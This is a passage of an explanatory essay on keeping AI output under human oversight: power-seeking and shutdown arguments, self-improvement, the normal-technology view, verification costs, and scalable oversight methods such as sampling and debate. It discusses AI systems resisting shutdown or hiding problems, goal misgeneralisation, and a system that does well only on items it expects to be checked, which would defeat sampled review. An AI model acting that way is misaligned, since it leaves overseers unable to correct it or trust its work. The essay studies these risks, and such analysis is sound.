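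Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. In a simple case, a machine can either shut down for good or stay on and then choose one of nine other states. If nothing is known about its goal, each of the ten states is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best for nine goals in ten.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this argument counts goals but doesn't predict behaviour. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An argument for catastrophe must show that agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Thorstad also argues that the counting method can be made to give the opposite result. Suppose designers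 replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave. By the same counting, going to Dreamland is now the best choice under most goals. Replying that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same means abandoning the method that made shutdown look unattractive.

Thorstad is less convincing on how badly wrong an AI system's goals could be. Part of the evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it were pursuing the goal of curing cancer.

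Others defend a weaker form of instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that power is useful for most goals under certain definitions of power, but also that no definition can rank every pair of options by power without some knowledge of the agent's goals. An agent that is content with most outcomes mainly needs the power to prevent the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please needs the power to bring about the few good ones. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and to predict much less in a world of many competing agents. *The Veto Variable* also derives an incentive to avoid human override, but concedes that this incentive alone does not predict what an agent will do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the argument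 needs strong further premises to show that AI systems would resist shutdown to a catastrophic degree.

The argument therefore doesn't prove that catastrophe will follow, but a much smaller effect would still be serious for oversight, which depends on people being able to update the proxy. A system with even a mild tendency to hide problems or delay a change of objective would lengthen the time between corrections, and people who had stopped reading its output would be slow to notice.

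### Runaway optimisation

The advertising program that spends until its credit runs out is a modest case of runaway optimisation, and its speed stays the same. An optimiser that makes itself better at optimising would be a more dramatic case.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted from an extract on Bookmate).

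Good's argument leaves open whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, took up that question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He considered the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves by using its improved abilities to redesign itself. Suppose a system makes itself 10% better, and each round of improvement yields half as much as the previous one. The gains level off at a total of 20%. If each round yields nine-tenths as much, they level off at 100%. If each yields at least as much as the last, the gains keep growing until something outside the calculation, such as a shortage of computing power, stops them.

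Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) addressed the same question by modelling the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, each gain increases the effort behind the next, so growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises quickly enough to offset the added effort.

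In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI system could improve its own abilities very rapidly. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy, which would leave no single system far ahead. Neither the series above nor Bostrom's fraction can settle the dispute, because using either one requires knowing how fast improvements get harder to find.

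Rapid self-improvement would be welcome in a system with the right objective, but dangerous in one with a wrong objective, for the reason Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows. If a system doubles its speed between one review and the next, the safe interval between reviews halves each time, and people cannot keep halving the time they take to understand what it has done. Bostrom's list also raises the worry that a system that kept its goals unchanged while improving itself would carry the original mistake forward.

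### Drexler's reply: services instead of agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes to think of AI systems as services that developers build to perform tasks, and rejects the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with goals of its own. A translation service could become far better than any human translator without having any plans for the world. Developing new services is also a task, so AI could automate it too. AI technology would then improve itself very quickly, but through research spread across many systems, without any system needing to rewrite itself.

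This arrangement, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, would avoid several steps in the argument for loss of control. A service with a bounded task has little use for extra resources or a longer life. A collection of services is also not equivalent to one agent that maximises a single goal, even if each service is perfectly rational. Optimising a system hard for a narrow task can even help, by restricting what else it can do. Drexler thinks people can guide and monitor research without being part of its fastest loop, and keep their closest attention for the applications that act on the world. Self-modifying agents might eventually become easy to build, but by then people would have comparably capable services to help them deal with the danger.

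One answer is that people want agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which can act for themselves will outperform those that only advise. Tarsney notes that language models are not very agentic on their own, but that people build them into larger systems that plan and carry out whole projects, because these can replace human labour. Maier and colleagues point out that AI companies are actively pursuing more agentic systems, so the companies evidently disagree with Drexler, who thought that general-purpose agents offered no compelling value. Many of these agents still work on bounded, assigned tasks, which fits Drexler's picture better than Good's.

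Another answer is that bounded services can do harm without forming an agent. The advertising program has a narrow job and no goal of preserving itself, yet it can still bankrupt the shop. If the shop also uses programs for listings and prices, and none of the three programs' measures includes the shop's reputation, all three may damage it. Drexler acknowledges that AI services could be addictive, help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study. Drexler's reply is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a capable AI system must resist correction, but a much weaker one to the theorem about omitted attributes, which doesn't require an agent with plans of its own.

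### Turner's reply: reward is not the goal

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm gives a system's behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alexander Turner, who had co-written the 2021 theorem on power-seeking, argued that a system trained this way doesn't necessarily want reward, though writers often describe it as an agent that does.

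Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens the processes the robot has just used to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and find the bin. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, training has not strengthened any tendency to press it. The robot could understand what the button does and still have no reason to seize it, much as a person can know that a drug is powerfully addictive and leave it alone. On this account, reward shapes a system by strengthening some of its processes, and what the system ends up pursuing is a separate question. Drexler had similarly argued that reinforcement learning systems do not seek their rewards and need not be agents.

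If Turner is right, we can't predict what a trained system will do by working out what would maximise its flawed reward function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine maximises its proxy as far as it can, but a trained model may not. The shop's listings program still does, because it tries many wordings and keeps whichever gets the most clicks. Turner's argument is about what systems learn from training, so it doesn't apply to a process that searches directly for the highest score.

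Another reply is that training might favour a system that seeks reward over one with better habits. A system that worked out how its trainers score it, and aimed at the score, would do well in every training environment, including those where honest work scores badly. Turner's argument shows that training need not favour such a system, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

A system that doesn't pursue reward may still pursue the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers trained it to open chests with keys, but which also acquired the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Maier and colleagues can accept Turner's point, since their argument starts from the premise that trained models do not satisfy their training objectives. That point arguably makes oversight more important, because developers who cannot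 infer a system's goal from its reward have to infer it from its behaviour. While keys were scarce, the agent's behaviour would have looked sensible, and its designers could have discovered the mistake only by watching it where keys were plentiful.

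## The view that slow human uptake limits the harm

The first two views mostly concern output that takes effect, but a great deal of output never does. If the clothing shop holds listings in a queue until someone reads them, the queued listings mislead nobody, however many the program writes. On the third view, much of the world already works this way. A new drug molecule can't help or harm patients until somebody makes it and gives it to them, and a bridge design can't carry traffic until somebody builds the bridge. People and institutions are slow to adopt new things, which is frustrating when those things are good but leaves time to find out which are bad.

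### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) made this case at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They divide the process into stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns these into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is its spread through the economy, which often requires new skills, laws and ways of organising work.

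These stages run at very different speeds. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours to learn by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but over more than two decades, because safety limited how much farther each new version could drive than the last. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. The gains came after factory owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

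Some of this slowness is sensible caution. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes an AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a firm can give it those tasks without checking its work, but if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

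### How people would keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a person who must approve every action usually becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system, which is close to what the first view predicts. But they regard approving every action as an extreme form of oversight, and they list many other forms, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs, limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse.

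The shop could use several of these. It could block any price cut of more than 30% until an employee approves it, pause the listings program whenever returns rise above a set level, and keep the old listings so it can restore them. Nobody would need to read 400 changes a day, but a limit on price cuts would not prevent false claims about infants' clothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms will pay for such controls because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can fill the gaps. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, known for its caution, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These are a few companies in an industry where crashes are easy to see and trace to the manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample, because researchers still dispute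 how much harm its recommendation algorithms cause and regulators were slow to act. They also exclude military AI from their analysis.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, clarifies the argument and in places qualifies it. It argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system could not overcome them by improving its own design. It also separates the economic argument, that uptake will be slow, from the safety argument, that people can control AI without first giving it the right values. A reader can accept either without the other, which matters for the third view because slow uptake is little evidence of whether people control the systems they already use.

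By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He argued that even then new medicines would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. He also warned researchers against using AI agents as black boxes and against automating peer review, which he thinks would hand control over the direction of research to AI systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation to study bottlenecks such as clinical trials. They say that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they also want to know whether drug testing could be made faster.

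### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer design shows how much one slow step can hold back a fast process. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If *p* is the automated share of the work and *s* is the number of times faster that share becomes, then *Amdahl's law* gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

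Suppose an employee takes 100 minutes to produce a product page, 90 to write it and 10 to check it. If a program does the writing (*p* = 0.9) ten times as fast (*s* = 10), the page takes 9 minutes to write and still 10 to check, so the overall speed-up is 100/19, or about 5.3. Even if the writing took no time, the check would still take 10 minutes, so the overall speed-up can't exceed 10.

The maximum speedup is lower where people do more of the work. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. With *p* at one third, instant coding and debugging would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast.

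Hiring more employees would let the shop check more pages at once, but each page would still take 10 minutes to check. The law's ceiling also depends on the shop finishing each check before it publishes the page. If the shop publishes pages unread, there is no 10-minute wait, and the ceiling no longer applies.

### The cost of certifying results

Many economists expect whole economies to behave similarly. If software accounted for 2% of an economy's work, then by Amdahl's law output would rise by only about 2% even if software took no time to produce. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and fit a model of them to American data. Within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Moving tasks from people to machines therefore raises growth, but the tasks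 left with people limit total output. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the paper's figures suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable after 2100. Many AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects within years.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks the slow task will often be checking. Where somebody is accountable for the result, as in law or medicine, AI output is only a draft. The net time saved is the time saved on drafting minus the time spent checking, which Frey calls the "verification tax". The speed-up can be smaller than Amdahl's law suggests, because a plausible draft by somebody else may take longer to check than one's own work. If checking the shop's product page took 40 minutes instead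 of 10, the speed-up would fall from 5.3 to about 2.

Frey takes the idea that checking is scarce from Catalini and colleagues. They expect many firms to skip the check, whereas Frey expects accountable firms to check and productivity gains to be disappointing. A case that Frey describes fits both predictions. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with invented citations and other AI-generated errors in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. The firm's own review missed the errors, but the opposing lawyers, who had a strong incentive to look for them, found them.

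### The reward for removing the human step

The main objection to the third view comes from Amdahl's law itself. As the rest of the work gets faster, the human step takes up a larger share of the total time, so the shop gains more by dropping it.

| Speed of the writing | Time per page with the check | Time per page without it | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.1 times |
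| 10 times as fast | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 12 times |
| 1,000 times as fast | 10.09 minutes | 0.09 minutes | 112 times |

In general, dropping the human step makes the process

1 + *s*(1 − *p*)/*p*

times as fast. With *p* = 0.9 this is 1 + *s*/9, which has no upper limit. An owner who would never skip the check to save a tenth of the time might well skip it to publish pages 100 times as fast.

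Economists have described the same effect in other terms. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's observation that automating some steps in a process raises the value of the human steps that remain. This is reassuring for the people who do those steps, but it also increases the reward for replacing them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives the economist Pascual Restrepo's formal definition, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task or the value of doing a little more of it also grows without limit.

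Automating the last parts of a job increases its potential speed the most. Under Amdahl's law, automating the first 90% of a job raises the maximum speedup from 1x to 10x, and automating the next 9% raises it from 10x to 100x. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds the same pattern across an economy, in which the more tasks depend on one another, the later most of the growth arrives. Bottlenecks can also ease quickly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which output can grow explosively despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

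History offers some support for this. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher recalls that faster weaving in industrial Britain made yarn scarce, and faster spinning then strained the supply of fibre, so each improvement created a reason for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor call removing people from the process an "ever-present temptation", but they expect the resulting safety risks to act as a natural check. That check will work if the firm that removes the human step soon suffers for it, but it is much less likely to work where the harm is slow to appear or falls on somebody else.

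In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to transform the world within about a decade, argues that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but one survey found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. This shows that AI can spread without an institution's approval, but not that anyone has stopped checking its output, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still makes the decision. A sepsis-prediction tool that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss supports the AI Futures Project's argument better. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it to explain why adoption is slow, yet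 hospitals had adopted it before anyone found the fault.

Another objection is that harm may not need uptake at all. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that weak links delay the benefits of AI but argues that they "may actually speed up the risks". Rapid growth requires automating the vast majority of the links in a chain, but breaking one can be enough to do great damage. Someone using AI to hack the financial system doesn't have to wait for banks to reorganise their work, and the banks' defences may depend on the same slow institutions that were supposed to provide protection.

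### What keeps the limit in place

A human step is most secure when the producer cannot remove it without anyone else's consent. Law can prevent its removal if enforced. Cruise, for example, could not keep its cars on the road after losing its licence. Some courts have begun to require human checks, and Frey mentions a federal judge in Texas who makes lawyers certify that they have checked any AI-drafted text by traditional research.

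Physical tests are even harder to speed up, because a faster computer doesn't make a patient respond to a drug any sooner. But a regulator could accept a simulation in place of some tests, and Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents regulators from doing so. Whether the substitution would weaken the protection depends on how well the simulation predicts what happens in patients.

Liability gives a firm a reason to check its work, provided that victims can trace the harm to the firm and the firm can pay, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the output. Ronacher points out that once factories made cloth, the individual weaver no longer answered for a bad piece, and the factory replaced it. A shop could similarly refund customers for bad listings if that were cheaper than hiring reviewers. This may be tolerable for scarves, but a refund can't undo the harm from an unsafe treatment on infants'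 clothing.

Another safeguard is that buyers can refuse a product without understanding every detail of it. A supermarket can turn away a supplier that offers no test results. But shoppers who can't tell a waterproof jacket from a shower-resistant one will find out which one they have only after buying it.

Habit, unfamiliarity and a shortage of trained staff also slow uptake, sometimes for decades, but not permanently. Factory owners eventually rebuilt their factories around electricity. A company's own promise to review everything is also unreliable, because the company can withdraw it when a competitor moves faster. And slow uptake doesn't protect anyone from a program that already has permission to trade, change prices or move money, since its output takes effect at once.

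AI companies are a difficult case for this view. When a company uses AI to write the code for its next model, it produces the code, reviews it and is its first user, so no outside buyer can reject it. The AI Futures Project argues that such companies face few of the usual obstacles to adoption, because they know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model as soon as they have it.

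## The view that checking can be scaled up with production

The fourth view is that people need not read everything, because checking is often much less work than producing, and machines can scale up both. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus states this as a rule: "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". The 10-minute check limited the shop's speed-up on a product page to 5.3 times. If a second program cut the check to one minute, the speed-up would be 10 times.

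### When checking is easier

A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, along with several where checking is no quicker than producing the answer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

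In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They acknowledge that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where producing an answer takes one word but judging it may mean working out the answer for oneself. They propose asking for an explanation as well, which is usually easier to judge than to write. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato state the asymmetry precisely for computer programs: finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements already supplied.

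Wei's list also includes a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build although any layperson can quickly see whether it works. This seems to overstate what a layperson can check. A visitor can see that the photographs load, but not that the site leaks passwords. A secure site has to withstand every possible attack, and ordinary browsing tests almost none of them. Still, somebody who finds a security hole can usually demonstrate it, so confirming a reported flaw is far easier than ruling flaws out. Several of the methods below rely on this by having machines search for flaws and people judge the ones they report.

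### Tests and specifications written in advance

Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. A teacher with an answer key can mark an exam in minutes, and a programmer with a good set of test cases can check code without reading it. According to the economists Fahn and Li, effective software teams have responded to AI-written code by moving their checking "upstream" in this way, because reading the code line by line takes too long.

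The clothing shop could adopt a rule that a listing may describe a jacket as waterproof only if the supplier's test certificate does. Once someone has written the rule, a computer can apply it to 400 listings or 40,000, so review capacity for this one kind of fault is practically unlimited. But a listing with the phrase "keep you dry in any storm" would pass even without a certificate, because the rule's author didn't think of that wording.

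Ordinary tests run a program on chosen examples. A *formal specification* states in mathematical language what the program must do for every input, and a computer can check a proof that the program does it. Such a proof covers the cases that testers never tried, but the specification can still fail to express what its author meant. Much work can't be formally specified. Fahn and Li mention strategy, policy analysis and much of software design, where deciding whether the work is good takes judgement.

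### The arithmetic of sampling

Where no rule will do, employees can read a random sample. If a share *p* of the listings is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen listings are all sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of seeing at least one faulty listing is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*.

| Share of listings that are faulty | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Working days at 100 a day |
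|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | less than 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 30,000 |

The sample doesn't have to grow with output. Reading 3,000 listings reveals as much about a program that writes 100 million as about one that writes 100,000, so finding common faults takes very little reading. Bodkin and colleagues use the same formula to plan their audits of researchers' understanding. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, and at low rates like this the auditors need clues about where to look.

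Reviewers who overlook some faults need larger samples. If they catch only 70% of faults, as in the shop, they must read about 4,300 listings instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing a fault that occurs in one listing in a thousand.

Rare disasters are a much bigger problem. Suppose the program writes 100,000 listings a year, and exactly one makes a false safety claim that could injure a child. A random sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including it. The employees would most likely find nothing wrong and correctly conclude that the fault rate is low, but they would have missed the dangerous listing.

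The formula also assumes that the employees draw their sample at random from all the output that matters. Suppose 1% of 4,000 listings are faulty, and the program wrote all 40 faulty ones on one day out of ten. A random sample of 300 from all ten days would have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty listing. If the employees save effort by taking all 300 from a single day, they have only a one-in-ten chance of picking the right day. A sample taken in October also can't reveal a fault that first appears in the December sales. If a system could tell which items people were going to check, it could do those well and the others badly, so even a large sample would be misleading.

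### Machines that help people judge

Instead of choosing listings at random, the shop could have an AI system read all 400 and report the suspicious ones to an employee, who would confirm or dismiss each report. This takes the employee less time than reading everything, but the employee depends on the system to report what matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) discusses "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable judge asks questions. In experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

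Leike and colleagues propose building up such help in stages, which they call *recursive reward modelling*. People first score an AI system's results on work they can judge unaided. A second model learns to predict their scores, and the system trains on those predictions. When the system is good enough, it helps people judge the next system, which does harder work. In the shop, employees could first train an assistant to compare listings with test certificates, a task they can check themselves. With its help, they could judge a system that summarises laboratory reports, and with help from both systems they might judge claims about a waterproofing treatment for infants' clothing. A related method, iterated amplification, combines answers to easier questions into a training signal for a harder one.

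Mistakes can travel up the chain. If each of five stages is sound 95% of the time, and no stage repairs an earlier error, the whole chain is sound only 77% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which such nested oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, with every method tested. Leike and colleagues want enough evidence to say confidently that each new system is better aligned than the current ones. They consider complete trust impossible and unnecessary.

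### Debate

An adviser is less able to mislead a judge if an opponent is looking for its mistakes. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, a person asks two AI systems where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person only has to judge this last point, without having to think of passports or compare every destination. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues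 say that only experiments can show where this is true.

The procedure is clearest for a calculation. Suppose a system reports the total of a million sales, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The system must then give a subtotal for each half of the sales. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong subtotal, and the system splits it again. After 20 rounds the disagreement is about a single sale, which the judge can check against the receipt.

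Irving and colleagues describe what this method can achieve using classes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. A judge working alone can settle problems in P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the problem's size. A judge who checks solutions supplied by an AI system can settle problems in NP, such as large Sudokus. With two debaters and enough turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves.

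The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an algorithm that never misapplies its own rules. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the proof doesn't show a person could supervise such powerful systems, and that a theory of scalable oversight has to centre on learning.

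Under similar assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debater that writes out every step of a calculation and an opponent that points to one wrong step. For a calculation with *s* steps, each a simple logical operation, the judge needs to read at most about log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits. For a billion steps, that is 33 bits, most of which identify the step to check.

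### Flaws that neither side can find

Real AI systems have limited computing power, which can help a dishonest debater. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors because it has none below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these reasons must be false, but an honest opponent can't say which without finding a factor, and that is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano consider this example simplified and think it probably wouldn't fool a judge. But when they ran debates between people, they could construct arguments whose flaws were just as hard to pinpoint for every physics question they were studying.

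They call these *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know the argument has a flaw, but neither knows where. Random checking fails here, as it does with rare faults, because nearly every step is sound and a single bad one ruins the conclusion.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one way round this. The debater who proposes an answer must write out an argument so complete that people could check every step if they had the time. If the argument is about a long legal contract, the opponent points to a doubtful passage, and people judge only a small, fixed number of passages, however long the contract is. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing even if its opponent has an unlimited amount. The method only works if such an argument exists, and an AI system may know things that nobody could spell out in steps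 a person can follow. The paper also leaves open what happens when the human judges are wrong about some questions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that avoids writing everything out. The proposer breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the opponent gives each a probability of being true. The proposer must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If the proposer has hidden a flaw that neither side can find, the opponent can give all the smaller claims low probabilities, and the proposer can't reliably show that any of them is wrong. The same tactic also defeats some honest arguments, so an honest proposer can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

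*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows why stability matters. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and a debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so at least a quarter of those the debater cites don't. An opponent who checks one cited paper at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. But if the debater says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the paper's rules, a debater that relies on a majority this fragile loses.

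The saving is large when each paper's reliability depends on further papers. If each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, and this repeats over three levels, a full check would cover about 970,000 sub-claims. If the chance of success at each level is one in four, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

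Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AI systems will always be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. They instead let a person question one system and spot-check its answers. This works under a similar condition, that a few wrong answers wouldn't change the result. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every calculation, because some results depend on every answer being right.

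So the theorems are most helpful for conclusions that can survive some errors, such as whether most of the evidence supports a treatment. They help much less with a claim like "this code has no security holes", which one mistake can make false. They also don't fully model a human judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debate can establish the right proposition while leading the judge to misinterpret it. For example, "No infant in our trial had a reaction" could be true but misleading if the trial had only five infants.

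There is also little record of these methods being used in practice. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Li and colleagues mention a partial exception in mathematical training, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

### Who checks the checker?

If a machine checks the work, somebody has to check the machine, and then whatever checks the machine. Even the theory of debate has needed checking. An early version of the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and became co-authors. An automated check can also make people scrutinise the work less afterwards, according to evidence cited by Fahn and Li.

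The regress of checking the checkers can end if each level leaves less to check than the one before. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, checks every step with a small core program, so people who trust that program don't need to read the proof, however long it is. The 2023 debate paper includes a Lean version of one of its theorems and tells readers to trust the constants there over those in the text.

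Somebody must still read the theorem's statement and decide whether it matches what they meant, because Lean could have accepted a valid proof based on the wrong definition of stability. But reading a page of definitions is much easier than reading a hundred pages of proof, so people can spend their time on the part that needs their judgement. This helps much less with a shop listing or a policy report, which has no short part that people can check in place of the whole.

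Another reply is to use several different checkers. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults, and their mistakes are independent, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5% of faults, at least 5% get through, however many checkers of the same kind are added. AI models trained on similar data may well share blind spots. People are a different kind of checker, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that replacing human judges with weaker models can lose much of the benefit of debate.

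### Why complete monitoring is impossible

Some researchers argue that no arrangement of checkers can be complete. Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, defines monitorability as the ability to accurately predict which advanced capabilities a system could show in response to every input it might receive. He argues that nobody can do this for advanced AI, even with another AI system as the monitor, because such systems are too complex and new abilities can emerge unexpectedly. He also cites van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's finding that an observer cannot always tell from a robot's program whether the robot will always obey a given set of rules.

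Results like this are related to Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, such as eventually stopping. Cousot and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for tools that analyse and verify programs.

But an overseer can choose which programs to accept. Some programs obviously stop, such as one that counts to ten and then ends. A company could accept only programs that come with a proof that they stop. It would reject some good programs, but it wouldn't have to solve the impossible problem of deciding whether any given program stops. Similarly, the shop's reviewers can catch 70% of faults even though nobody can guarantee that they will catch them all.

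Yampolskiy's conclusion does count against any plan that requires people to foresee everything an advanced system could do. A system that passes 10,000 tests may still have a dangerous ability that none of them revealed. Like Wiener, he also warns that people may react too slowly to supervise machines as they act.

### Limits on unchecked work

Since some faults will escape any check, defenders of this view also want to restrict what unchecked work can do. The shop could publish unread listings for scarves but hold back any listing that makes a safety claim. Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, a company whose researchers can't explain a piece of work must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases. A team responsible for repeated failures would lose its authority to release anything. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops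 a method, with formal guarantees, for making AI agents act more cautiously while they are running.

Such limits change what the checkers have to get right. An employee who can't tell whether a safety claim is true can still see that a listing makes one and hold the listing until a chemist has checked the claim. This protects customers only if the program can't publish the listing before then.

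## Does output wait for review or take effect unread?

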